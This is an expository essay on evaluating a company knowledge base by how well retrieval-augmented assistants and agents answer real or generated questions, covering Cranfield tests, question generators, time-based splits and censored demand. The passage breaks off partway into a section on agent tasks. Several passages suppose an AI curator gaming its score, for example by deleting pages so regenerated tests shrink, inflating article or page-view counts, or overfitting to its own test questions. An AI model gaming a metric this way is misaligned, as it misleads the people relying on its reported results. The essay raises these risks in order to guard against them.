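# Judging a knowledge base by the questions and tasks it supports

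## Judging a knowledge base by the work it supports

A knowledge base is the collection of documents that an organisation's people and AI systems consult to answer questions and get work done. It typically holds policies, manuals, how-to guides, wiki pages and old support tickets, which many people wrote over many years and few have reread since. Employees used to search these collections by hand. Now an AI assistant often does the searching, and an AI agent may also add, correct and delete documents on its own. Someone has to decide what makes one version of the collection better than another. A natural answer is that the better version lets the assistants and agents that read it answer more questions correctly and finish more of their tasks.

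### From documents to answers

Most assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search the documents and then answer from what they found. Software splits each document into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs long. It then indexes the passages, commonly by converting each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, a search component called the retriever converts it in the same way and picks the handful of passages whose numbers are closest. A language model then receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. The retriever and the model together make up the *reader*. An agent that acts on what it finds, for example by opening a support ticket, is also a reader.

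The model receives only the passages that the search returns, so an accurate, well-written document can still fail to improve the answer. Splitting documents into passages may separate a rule from its exception, or an outdated page may match the question better than its replacement. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, interviewed 13 practitioners whose assistants drew on material such as HR documents, internal wikis and ticketing systems. The interviewees complained of files scattered across systems and formats, and of abbreviations that meant different things in different documents. They also struggled to choose a passage length, since short passages lose their context and long ones give the model too much text.

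The *curator* is the person or AI agent that edits the collection. It can write a missing page, correct a figure, merge overlapping pages, retitle a page in the words users search with, add links, or delete content. In the simplest setting, the curator doesn't change the reader, so any change in the answers comes from a change in the documents.

### The downstream score

The downstream score puts the reader's performance into one number. For a knowledge base K,

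V(K) = Σ w(q) · u(reader(K, q)), summed over the test questions q.

The reader answers each question q using K. The scoring rule u turns the answer into a number, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the weight w(q) sets how much that question counts. If the weights add up to 1, V(K) is a weighted average of the scores. A "question" can also be a task, such as resolving a customer's complaint, and u then scores the outcome. The value of an edit that turns K into K′ is V(K′) − V(K).

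Anyone who uses the formula has to decide which questions to include, how to weight them, which reader answers them, and how u scores answers that are wrong, partly right or missing. A toy example shows how much these choices matter. A company has three documents: a 2023 travel policy, with a hotel limit of $150 a night and instructions for booking flights; a 2025 notice that raises the hotel limit to $200; and a guide to replacing laptops. Staff ask four questions, each weighted by how often they ask it. The reader fetches one passage per question, and for hotels it fetches the old policy. The curator then deletes the 2023 policy.

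| Question | Weight | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the hotel limit? | 0.4 | 0 (answers $150) | 1 (answers $200) |
| How do I book a flight? | 0.3 | 1 | 0 (finds no answer) |
| How do I replace a laptop? | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Can I expense a gym membership? | 0.1 | 0 (finds no answer) | 0 (finds no answer) |
| **V(K)** | | **0.5** | **0.6** |

The deletion raises the score by 0.1. With equal weights the score doesn't change, because the reader gets two of the four questions right both before and after. A stronger reader that fetches both travel documents and goes by the later date would have scored 0.9 before the edit, so the same deletion lowers its score by 0.3. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, since an employee might act on it, the original reader goes from 0.1 to 0.6 and the deletion looks much better. And if the test set had no flight question, losing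 the flight instructions would not have affected the score.

Correcting the hotel figure in the 2023 policy is a better edit, because it keeps the flight instructions and brings the original reader to 0.9. A curator that can compare V across candidate edits has a reason to prefer this correction, which a rule like "remove outdated documents" alone would not give it.

### Why an AI curator needs a score

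A human editor usually has some feel for what colleagues need, but an AI agent that considers thousands of possible edits needs a way to rank them. *A Survey of Ontology Evaluation Techniques* (Brank, Grobelnik and Mladenić, 2005) makes the same point about ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Software that builds ontologies automatically needs a measure to pick the best of many candidates, tune its settings, or steer its search.

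Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, applied this idea to documents. They kept the retriever and the language model fixed and looked for new entries that would raise the total score when added to the collection. Their method runs each training question twice, with and without retrieved documents. Where the documents help, a language model condenses the useful passages into one short entry, and the method adds it to the collection. Scores rose in all 48 combinations of question set, RAG method and model, by 2.14 points on average. In one fact-checking test, plain retrieval from the original documents lowered the model's score from 34.2 to 32.8, while retrieval with the new entries included raised it to 37.9. The downstream score can therefore guide a curator, at least one that only adds entries. The method never deletes a document, removes a duplicate or resolves a contradiction,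 and the curator of an old company wiki would probably spend much of its time on those jobs.

In practice, organisations often use looser measures. Of the 13 practitioners Brehme and colleagues interviewed in 2025, eight had people check answers by hand, and three tracked the number of daily requests as a sign of acceptance and adoption. Request counts are fair evidence of adoption, but activity counts make poor targets for a curator. The number of articles written is probably the worst. The better collection in the toy example had fewer documents, and twenty rewordings of the laptop guide would multiply the count without fixing one answer. Page views rise when staff must open five pages to find one fact, and fall when the assistant simply gives them the fact. An agent rewarded for either number could easily raise it without helping anyone. This is an instance of the Goodhart effect, in which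 a measure loses its link to the goal once someone optimises it. V(K) can suffer from this too, but raising it at least requires better answers to some set of questions.

### Inspection and use

Researchers can evaluate a knowledge base *intrinsically*, by inspecting its contents, or *extrinsically*, by measuring how well it supports what people use it for. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) lists completeness, consistency and redundancy as intrinsic criteria. It describes extrinsic evaluation as showing that the knowledge improves performance on a suite of tasks, which stakeholders find easier to understand than intrinsic measures.

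Sparck Jones gave the basic argument for extrinsic evaluation in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994). She wrote that indexing is only as good as the use made of it. Each use is a separate occasion, so an evaluator can only infer average performance from many of them. This is a good reason for V(K) to be a sum over questions. She also wanted test data to be realistic and representative, down to the relative frequency of topics, which is a reason for the weights in that sum.

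Her evidence came from information retrieval, where the extrinsic idea was first tried on a large scale. In the 1950s librarians argued about how to organise documents, mostly on philosophical grounds, as Robertson (2008) recalls in *On the history of evaluation in IR*. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, proposed testing the schemes against each other instead. His project indexed 18,000 aeronautical papers under four rival schemes and ran 1,200 search questions. As Cleverdon (1991) recounts in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, each question came from a single document in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that document. All four schemes succeeded between 74% and 82% of the time. Human error explained most of the failures, and only one in twenty had any connection to the indexing scheme. According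 to Robertson, the faceted classification came last until the researchers changed how the card index represented it, and then it came first. This was an early sign that a good scheme can score badly in a test of the whole system because of a flaw in another part.

Critics objected most strongly to the questions. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago pointed out that the project had based them on documents in the test collection. Such a question may repeat the document's wording, and it always has an answer in the files, which an employee's question may not. Critics also said that finding one source document is a weak test, and that the measure did not reflect how much irrelevant material was retrieved with it.

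Cleverdon defended the method on practical grounds. In an earlier trial, two teams had each indexed some 15,000 documents and then met to compare results. They could not agree on which documents were relevant, and at the end of the second day they were still arguing about what the first question meant. Writing the question from a document settles in advance what counts as success. Sparck Jones, in *The Cranfield tests*, took a position between the two men's. Nobody had shown that source-document questions look or behave differently from ordinary ones, and later tests of other kinds also found little difference between indexing languages. Still, she took seriously the question of whether the source documents could have affected the results. This seems right, because the possible bias had been identified but not measured.

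The second Cranfield project again asked authors for questions, but it removed the source documents from the collection and had people judge the relevance of the rest. It tested 29 indexing languages with 1,400 documents and 279 questions. Single words taken from the documents beat nearly all of the elaborate languages, a result that Cleverdon says neither his team nor anyone else had considered remotely possible. Inspecting the languages probably would not have revealed this.

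At Cranfield the questions came from the documents, but in *The Role of Competency Questions in Enterprise Engineering* (1995), Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox of the University of Toronto let the questions determine the content. They were building ontologies of business operations, and they began with *competency questions* that the finished ontology would have to answer, such as what would happen to orders if the firm bought another machine. In the University of Toronto's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology*, the builder describes motivating scenarios, draws informal questions from them, defines a vocabulary, restates the questions in formal logic, and then writes the definitions and constraints. The ontology is adequate if its axioms are necessary and sufficient to represent and solve the questions. In terms of V(K), logical deduction replaces the reader and the scoring rule is pass or fail.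 Starting from scenarios removes the worry that the questions merely echo the contents, but the ontology's adequacy extends only to the questions its builders thought to ask.

In 2004, Porzel and Malaka judged an ontology by the output of an application that used it. According to a survey by Brank and colleagues, the application was a speech recognition system that used the ontology mainly to estimate how closely related two concepts were. The score came from comparing the system's interpretations of sentences with ones that people had supplied. The survey lists three drawbacks: a result for one task may not carry over to another, the ontology may have only a small and indirect effect on the output, and ontologies can be compared only if they all fit the same application. *Exploiting Users' Feedbacks* reports that developers often skip this kind of test, and suggests that they may find it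 hard to separate the ontology's effect from the application's.

The usual remedy is to hold everything constant except the knowledge. Heist, Hertling and Paulheim (2023), in *KGrEaT*, did this for knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of entities and relations. Researchers had long enlarged and corrected such graphs assuming that this would improve results on tasks, but had rarely checked. The framework ran 26 tasks on five public graphs, one of them in two versions. Graphs with more entities did not reliably perform better. The 2022 version of DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, had no clear advantage over the 2016 version, although some of the test sets derive from a 2015 edition, which may have favoured the older one. Wikidata gave the best recommendations when the test covered only items it contained, yet its accuracy on analogies was 0.001, against 0.265 for the newer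 DBpedia. Wikidata was too big for the full set of numerical representations used for the other graphs, so the processing was not held entirely constant and may explain part of that gap.

People who agree that a knowledge base should be judged by its use hold broadly four views about what to measure. Some would have a language model write questions from the documents, which is Cranfield's method with a tiny fraction of the labour. Others trust only questions that real users asked and that the curator cannot see. A third group wants to score the tasks that agents complete, because they consider answering questions only part of the work. A fourth prefers to inspect the documents themselves for errors, gaps and contradictions, whether or not a test set covers them. These groups disagree on six points: how to divide credit between the documents and the reader; whether generated questions are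 realistic enough to predict results on real ones; how much weight each question deserves; how to score abstention, when an assistant declines to answer; how to prevent overfitting, when a curator improves results only on its own test questions; and what a document is worth for questions that nobody has asked yet.

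## The case for questions generated from the documents

An organisation that sets up an assistant usually has thousands of documents and no record of what people will ask it. A language model can still read the documents and write the questions quickly and cheaply. *YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source question generator that rebuilt seven subject tests from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, using a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Each test took less than five minutes and cost less than $2 to produce.

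Generated questions have advantages besides low cost. Real queries probably cluster on a few popular pages, while a generator can cover every document, including those that are rarely opened but vital in an emergency, such as a disaster-recovery guide. Each question comes with an answer and the document that contains it, so when the model answers incorrectly, the curator can check whether the search missed the document or the model misread it. When a document changes, the generator can write new questions the same day.

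Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* that a language model can write a question and its correct answer fairly easily, because the passage in its prompt contains all the knowledge it needs. The system being tested has to find that passage among thousands, so having language models write tests for language models is less circular than it may seem. Good wrong options for a multiple-choice exam are much harder for the model to write, so Guinet and colleagues discarded questions in which a wrong option was too similar to the right answer.

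Companies already make decisions this way. In *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) tested whether Dell's support assistant should search twice per question, the second time with a reworded query. They used 115 synthetic queries, each derived from a known support article. The right article reached the top ten results for about 51% of the queries with one search and for 44% to 48% with two. A difference of four to seven queries is weak evidence that the second search does harm, but the result gave Dell little reason to add it.

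### From passage to test question

A generator starts by splitting the documents into passages and sampling some of them. Suppose it picks this one from the laptop guide in the earlier example:

> Staff can replace a laptop after three years. They order the new one in the IT portal and ask their manager to approve the request. Anyone who loses a laptop should phone the IT desk instead, and it will lend them one the same day.

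The prompt asks a language model for questions that a colleague might ask without having seen the passage. It also asks for the answer and for the exact words that support it. Suppose the model returns two candidates:

| Candidate question | Answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I lost my laptop. How do I get another one? | Phone the IT desk, which will lend you one the same day. | Kept |
| What exception does this guide make, and what should staff do then? | If they lose a laptop, they should phone the IT desk. | Rejected |

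Both answers are correct, and the last sentence of the passage supports both. The second question fails because nobody could tell what it is about without the guide open.

Several filters check for such faults. The first tests whether the passage contains the answer. *YourBench* compares each supporting quotation with the passage, scores the match from 0 to 1, and keeps the question if the average is above 0.85. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the answer. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to remove any question that the supplied evidence can't answer.

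A second filter removes wording that refers to the source. Guinet and colleagues searched for words such as "documentation", "paper" and "study". A list of forbidden words will always miss some synonyms, and among the ten sample questions they printed from one exam, one still asks about "the reference" and another about "the manuscript".

The third filter submits the question to the search system and keeps it only if its source document comes back at or near the top. This removes vague questions like "Who approves the request?", which could belong to fifty documents. But it also removes questions that reveal search failures the curator should fix. In the earlier example, a question about the hotel limit, written from the 2025 notice, would bring back the 2023 policy instead, so the filter would discard it. It seems better to send the questions that fail this filter to a person, who can tell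 a vague question from a document that is hard to find.

*YourBench* then groups questions that are nearly identical in meaning, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the size of the group. The weight reflects how often the models generated the question, which may have little to do with how often staff ask it.

Finally, people audit a sample of the questions. For *YourBench*, 20 trained annotators checked 2,000 questions against their sources, with three ratings per question, and judged about 85% valid. The rest had passed the automatic filters but were unclear, unanswerable or otherwise faulty. Many of these faults probably do little harm when a curator compares two versions of a knowledge base, because the reader fails the same bad question both times.

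A wrong answer key is more dangerous. The "known" answer is only what the source document states, and *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) warns that other documents may contradict it or give a more accurate answer. Suppose a question about the hotel limit was written from the 2023 travel policy, and its official answer is $150. If the curator corrects the policy to $200, the reader starts giving the right answer and is marked wrong. Regenerating the question from the corrected page fixes this, but then the curator is in effect writing its own answer key. If it had changed the limit to $2,000 by mistake, the new key would contain the same mistake. Someone has to check the answers to questions about edited pages against a source that the curator did not write.

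### Controlling the mix of questions

A generator that uses one fixed prompt tends to produce long, well-formed questions full of technical terms. Employees also type fragments, explain their situation first, or don't know the official name of the thing they want. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, DataMorgana, that lets its operator specify this variety. The operator describes types of question and user in plain language and gives each a probability, such as 30% for search keywords and 60% for novices. For every question, the tool draws one type from each list, picks a document at random, and puts the descriptions and the document into the prompt. The model writes three candidates, and the tool filters them and keeps one. From the laptop passage, one draw might produce "lost laptop loan" and another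 a polite two-sentence request from a new employee.

Filice and colleagues tried this on 147 research articles about coronaviruses, generating 2,019 questions with each method. The fixed prompt produced 573 different grammatical openings, and DataMorgana produced 1,248. Most of the extra variety came from the question types. Removing the user personas made little difference, at least with the four they had defined.

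*YourBench* pools questions from several language models to get variety. Annotators judged 96% of the questions from OpenAI's o3 mini valid, but those questions were repetitive. Qwen2.5 32B produced the most varied set, with somewhat lower validity.

The probabilities, however, are the operator's guess about future users, and a bad guess produces a varied test of the wrong questions. Carmel and colleagues, whose 895 questions came from DataMorgana, describe these questions as projections of anticipated needs and advise caution in drawing conclusions about real use. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether results on generated questions carry over to real ones.

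### Choosing questions that separate good systems from bad

If every system gets the same questions right, a test can't rank them, however well written it is. Guinet and colleagues dealt with this using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the questions together. The probability that a system with ability θ answers a multiple-choice question correctly is

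P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−d(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, g is the chance of guessing right, and d is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability, θ. Software takes a table of which systems answered which questions correctly and looks for the values of θ, b, d and g that make those results most likely.

A question with four options has g = 0.25. If b = 0 and the discrimination d is 2, a weak system (θ = −1) has a 34% chance of answering correctly and a strong one (θ = 1) has a 91% chance. If d is 0.2, the chances are 59% and 66%, so the answer gives almost no information about which system is stronger. Guinet and colleagues repeatedly fitted the model and dropped questions with low discrimination. The exams became steadily more informative on three of their four document collections, but progress was uneven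 on the fourth, which consisted of financial filings.

They also split θ into parts for the language model, the retriever and the worked examples in the prompt. A better retriever often raised scores by more than a larger language model did. Guessing matters less for questions with free-text answers, and Carmel and colleagues left g out when they applied the method to the teams in a 2025 competition. In one of the competition's two sessions, the estimated abilities ranked the teams almost exactly as the official scores had. The agreement was looser in the other session.

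A curator could use the same formula by keeping the reader fixed and treating each version of the knowledge base as a test taker. Neither study did this, since both kept the documents constant. Dropping questions with low discrimination is risky when the versions are the test takers. Suppose the reader fails a question with every existing version because the relevant page is badly titled. The question's discrimination would be close to zero, so the procedure would drop it, and the curator would never get credit for fixing the title.

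The MMLU experiment also suggests care with scores on single subjects. Averaged over subjects, the tests from *YourBench* ranked the language models in exactly the same order as the originals, but for individual models on individual subjects, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. The overall ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between models, but a curator who has just rewritten the travel pages needs a reliable score on travel, and would want many more questions on that subject than a general test provides.

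### From single passages to simulated companies

RAGAS and ARES, two evaluation toolkits from 2023, were early to use generated questions. ARES kept a question only if searching for it returned its source as the top result. RAGAS later linked passages that shared people, things or topics, so that a model could write questions that needed more than one document. Later generators added control over question types, and some follow longer chains of evidence. Lin and colleagues extract a network of facts from research papers published within a chosen period, sample a path through it, and have a model write a question whose answer lies at the end of the path. They can choose a later period as models learn the older papers. On their questions about AI research, the DeepSeek V3.2 model scored 38% without documents, 44% with ordinary retrieval, and 76% with the best method that used both the papers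 and the network.

Questions written by linking existing documents can be strange. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, cite one about which platform features in three articles, from a music trade publication, a games site and a health news page. Nobody would ask this at work. For their own benchmark, HERB, experts first wrote 41 question templates that staff at a software company might use, such as which proposed features a team never built. Language models then generated a fictional company around the answers, with 530 employees and 39,190 items, mostly chat messages and code changes. HERB has 815 questions with answers and 699 without.

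Because the evidence for each answer is known, HERB can separate search failures from reading failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 25 out of 100 as a search agent and 86 when given only the relevant evidence. The best search agent in that 2025 study reached 33.

Newer work uses HERB to test changes to the collection itself. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) added a page for each recurring person, project or product, with links to every document that mentions it. The change was tested with GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 on HERB's 238 content questions and two other benchmarks. Averaged over the three benchmarks, overall quality was 6.4 to 11.7 points higher than when searching the plain files. A curator could make the same change to a company wiki, so this kind of test can detect better organisation as well as better facts.

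*WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the work. Its software expands a short project summary into plans, tasks and daily diaries for up to 25 fictional employees. It writes the questions and answers from the diaries, then writes emails from the same diaries. The systems under test see only the emails. The latest frontier models averaged below 80% on each of the four datasets.

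Simulated companies are good for comparing readers and trying out ways of organising documents, but they can't be used to check whether a real company's travel policy is any good. That requires questions that come from the company's own documents.

### What the questions cannot reveal

A question written from a document cannot show that another document is missing. In the earlier example, 10% of staff questions ask whether they can expense a gym membership, and no page covers it. The generator has no passage to base that question on, so a curator who adds the missing page does not raise the score on the existing test. If the test is regenerated, it will include questions written from the new page, and the reader will probably answer them correctly whether or not staff need that information.

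Deletion causes a worse problem. If the curator removes the flight instructions and the generator then writes a fresh test, the test won't include the flight question, so the score doesn't fall. A curator could reach 100% by deleting every page except a single clear one. The simplest protection is to keep questions from deleted documents in the test until a person confirms that nobody needs the answers. HERB avoids the problem because its questions came before its documents.

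The pipeline does produce one clue about gaps. To write a question that needs two documents, the software of Carmel and colleagues has a model propose questions that the first document answers only in part, then searches for a second document with the rest. If none of the candidates fits, the model is instructed to return "null". A curator could collect these failures as hints about missing pages. They would only point to gaps in topics related to existing documents. The laptop guide might lead to a question about laptop insurance, but hardly to one about gym memberships.

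## The case for held-out questions from real users

A generator could not have written the gym-membership question, but it is easy to find in the assistant's logs. Supporters of real queries rely on examples like this. They argue that a knowledge base exists for its users, and that only users' questions show what it lacks, how users word their problems and which problems they have most often. They conclude that the company should collect these questions, have experts answer them, and hide some from the curator as a held-out set.

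In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind at Argonne National Laboratory, which runs supercomputers for researchers. They traced a group of failed questions to five AI coding tools that the documentation did not cover. When they drafted a page about the tools and gave it directly to the model, the share of required facts that its answers used rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 0.060, so the gain came from the page's content, not the added length. Only four of the 68 test questions concerned the new page, and a live assistant would have to search for the page, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

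In the logs, 76% of the required facts that the search failed to retrieve were already in the documentation. A curator who wrote a new page for every failed question would often duplicate an old one that needed a better title.

Real users' wording is also hard to imitate. *Benchmarking retrieval for agents on messy real-world company knowledge* (Bauer, 2026) observes that people put several questions, a pasted error and a reference to something they said earlier into one message. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) tested two search methods on the help centre of Wix, a website builder. The better method scored 0.81 out of 1 for retrieving the needed information on 200 real customer queries, and about 0.97 on questions that GPT-4o wrote from the articles. Wording explains only part of that difference, because 27% of the real queries needed more than one article and none of the generated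 ones did.

Curators can also use real users' questions to set priorities. One opening question appeared 33 times in Argonne's 1,229 sessions, so a curator would know to start there, although it is debatable how much extra weight a frequent question deserves.

### Building the test set

The first step is to sample logs and tickets from the whole period, including conversations that went badly. Software then removes personal data. *SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed names, phone numbers, account and order numbers, and temporary links from support tickets at Tencent Cloud. Replacing a detail is often better than deleting it. "Can Maria approve my laptop?" should become "Can my manager approve my laptop?", since the question makes no sense without a person in it.

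Next, someone groups the paraphrases and records how many messages each group contains. Jiang and colleagues grouped 2,320 user messages into 1,512 distinct questions. An AI agent then drafted an answer to each question from sources it had opened, and a human reviewer accepted, edited or rejected the draft. Cohen and colleagues relied on people throughout. A support expert wrote each answer, three others voted on it, and two senior experts checked the whole set.

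Many old tickets are unreliable, so an expert has to check any answer copied from one, even though copying alone would take less work. At Argonne, 18% of the ticket threads marked complete had not been resolved, and 319 resolved threads had never been marked complete. *RAGAL* (2026), which describes an assistant for a government agency, reports that noise and perfunctory resolutions made up roughly 30% of resolved tickets. Technicians there often wrote only "solved" in the resolution field and attached the fix as a note. *RAFT* (2026), on a search system for support cases, also reports that closed tickets do not always contain useful evidence of the diagnosis or the repair.

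The instructions to the experts also affect which questions end up in the test. Cohen and colleagues told their experts to use only the existing articles, which makes a clean test of a search system but excludes every question the articles can't answer. When the test is for a curator, the experts should answer from everything they know and note whether the documents contain the answer. The gym question then stays in the test and scores 0 until someone adds the missing page.

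### Why the split should follow time

Some of the questions will guide the curator's edits and the rest will test them. Dividing the messages at random can put paraphrases of one question in both sets. If the curator gets three quarters of the messages, a question that two people asked has a 37.5% chance (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) of landing in both sets, and one that 33 people asked is almost certain to. The curator can then write a page for that question and get credit for it again in the test, even if the page helps with nothing else.

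Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured this leak in three popular question sets with random splits. Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data, and most of the pairs differed by only a word or two. On one of the sets, Natural Questions, a program that copied the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7% overall. It scored 69.4% on questions with a paraphrase in the training data and 0% on those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. The best system overall scored 71.3% on the first group and 34.5% on the second. A curator writes documents instead of training a system on questions, but a page of memorised answers would have much the same effect.

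Keeping each group of paraphrases on one side of the split stops that leak. A random split can still give the curator information from the future, which *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leaks in biomedical data, calls look-ahead leakage. For example, questions from November may reveal a policy change, and the curator then gets credit for knowing about it in October. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a poor split inflated the score of a model that predicted which lines of code programmers would remove. The model scored 0.83 when the data was split by file and 0.72 when the test data came later in time. The paper recommends testing forward from several cutoff dates and reporting the spread of scores.

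Yan and colleagues sorted 2,000 Tencent Cloud tickets by date within each of nine product areas. An AI system used the earliest three quarters of the tickets in each area to edit the support agent's instructions and reference files, and the researchers kept the last quarter for testing. After four rounds of editing, the agent solved 81.8% of the later tickets, up from 30.0%. The customers in this test were simulations built from the real tickets. All of the tickets had originally gone to human staff, so the test could not show whether the edits spoiled answers that the old files already got right. Edits do carry this risk, since 21% to 28% of the tickets solved after one round failed after the next, though some of those failures may be due to chance variation between simulated conversations.

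A split by time does not remove all repetition, since people will ask about lost laptops in both March and October. This repetition is legitimate, because an edit that answers the October question helps someone in October. But it can hide a lack of improvement on new questions. If 60% of later questions repeat old ones, and the score on those rises from 50% to 90% while the score on new questions stays at 50%, the total rises from 50% to 74%. It seems best to report scores for the two groups separately as well as together.

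### Company Knowledge Bench

Kapa, a company that sells search over company documents, published the results of its Company Knowledge Bench in October 2026. The benchmark has 1,000 cases from production data. Each contains a real query, a copy of the documents from when the query came in, and a rule for which passages the search must return. For a question about which plans include single sign-on and how to enable it, the rule might require both the pricing page and the setup guide. A forum post that repeats the pricing information doesn't count, because the pricing page is the better source.

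| Search method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Combined keyword and meaning search | 0.41 |
| The same, with a second model reordering the results | 0.50 |
| Agent with a plain text-search tool (Luna) | 0.54 |
| Splitting the query into simpler ones | 0.56 |
| Agent with a plain text-search tool (Sol) | 0.61 |
| Kapa Default | 0.61 |
| Kapa Deep | 0.65 |

Bauer acknowledges potential bias because retrieval is core to Kapa's product, and the company built all seven systems and processed the documents with its own software. Kapa Deep's first place is therefore weak evidence that it is better than a competitor's product. The difficulty of the test is more believable, because Kapa had an incentive to report a high score but reported 0.65.

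The benchmark compares search methods on a fixed set of documents. A curator could not use it unchanged, because merging the pricing page with the setup guide would break a rule that names the two passages. The cases would need to specify correct answers instead. The benchmark also counts returning nothing as correct when the documents hold no useful evidence for a query. This is fair to the search system, but it leaves the employee who asked about gyms without an answer.

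### Measuring outcomes with live users

An experiment with live users can check a test set's estimate of whether people would get help. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned customers to the old support assistant or a new one for two weeks. The new assistant resolved 42.7% of product and technical conversations without a human, compared with 33.7% for the old one (95% confidence interval for the gain: 8.4 to 9.6 points). For people cancelling a subscription or service, the share was 66.6%, compared with 61.9%. The new assistant also sent 68.8% of cases to the right human team, compared with 38.2%, though this result came from a much smaller sample of 356 decisions per group. A customer who gives up can look like one who needed no human, but satisfaction scores and thumbs-down ratings were no worse with the new assistant.

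LinkedIn gave the new assistant different prompts, a different search method and a new evaluation process that guided further changes, all together, and left the document collection unchanged. The experiment therefore shows how to measure outcomes but doesn't estimate the value of documents. Wang and colleagues point out that their system can't produce a correct answer when no authoritative document exists.

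To value documents, a company would give both groups the same assistant and let each group's assistant search a different version of the knowledge base. The difficulty is the amount of traffic this needs. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. A rise from 33.7% to 42.7% needs about 450 per group, but a rise of one point needs about 35,000. A page that matters in 1% of conversations can't raise the total by more than one point. Live experiments therefore suit large batches of edits, and a test set is more practical for judging a single page.

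### Starting without logs or labels

Even before a new assistant has logs, real questions can be found in records of customers and employees asking people for help. *AI Knowledge Assist* (Laskar, Bouvier Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) used call transcripts from 20 clients of Dialpad, a call-centre software company. A language model extracts questions and answers from each call, software groups similar ones, and a model drafts one or more entries per group for a knowledge manager to approve.

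Two in-house evaluators checked the results for 100 conversations. They approved 107 entries from a small model the team had trained for the job and 98 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They preferred the trained model's entries in 25% of comparisons and Gemini's in 17%, and called the other 58% ties. The paper's headline figure of over 90% accuracy comes from a judge model, whose verdicts matched the human evaluators' about 90% of the time. Approval means that an entry looked correct and useful, and nobody tested whether later callers got better answers. A company could test this by drafting entries from one month's calls and trying them on the next month's questions, since entries tested on the calls they were drafted from would already contain the answers.

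Where there are no transcripts either, *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) recommends writing test queries with future users rather than generating them, because language models are sensitive to phrasing. Organisations can also run a survey, as researchers at Warsaw University of Technology did with students.

Cost is a more lasting problem. Generated questions cost very little, while each of Wix's 200 expert answers took the time of several people. With only 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, although comparing two versions on the same questions is usually more precise. Some organisations already have suitable labels. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a test of 132 real support cases whose answers specialists had approved during routine quality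 checks. The team did not check those answers again, so some correct responses may have counted as failures.

### People who stop asking

Logs record only the questions people still ask. An employee who gets no answer about gym memberships may not try again, and may tell colleagues not to bother. Statisticians would call this *censored demand*, a need that exists but leaves no record.

A knowledge base can look better than it is when people stop asking the questions it fails to answer. With the hotel figure corrected, the company in the toy example scores 0.90, because the only failure is the gym question, which has a weight of 0.1. Suppose that four in five of the people with that question stop asking. Out of every 100 original questions, 92 remain, and the assistant answers 90 of them. The score rises to 0.98 although nobody has improved a document. Adding the gym page now seems to raise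 the score by 0.02 instead of 0.10, so the curator will probably work on something else.

Studies that learn from logs often have to assume that this problem doesn't arise. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), which concerns chatbots that ask clarifying questions, explicitly assumes that users will tolerate the questions without leaving and that past conversations represent future users.

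Some of the demand missing from an assistant's log appears in other channels. In the Tencent Cloud data, about 40% of the tickets went to a human at the start of the conversation, and the other 60% did so after several failed exchanges. The assistant's log would contain little about the first group, but the tickets contain their full questions. This is a good reason to sample every channel through which people ask for help. Such a sample would still miss anyone who asked a colleague or gave up, and a survey may be the only way to reach them.

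A company can also keep failed questions in the test at their original weight after people ask them less often. Once it has added the gym page and told staff about it, it can get some idea from the logs of how many people had stopped asking.

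## The case for measuring completed agent tasks

An agent can answer every question about a refund policy correctly and still refund the wrong item. As companies let agents issue refunds, close accounts and order replacement cards, some people argue that a knowledge base for such agents should be judged by whether they complete these tasks correctly, not by how well they answer questions.

The case for measuring completed tasks is strongest when an agent could know every rule and still fail. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes such a task at a fictional bank. A customer asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. An agent that follows this order gets stuck at the second step, because the bank refuses business checking to anyone with a closed account. If the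 agent closes the personal checking account before opening the new savings account, the customer's only remaining account is 12 days old, and the bank requires one at least 14 days old to open savings. The agent has to open both new accounts before it closes either old one.

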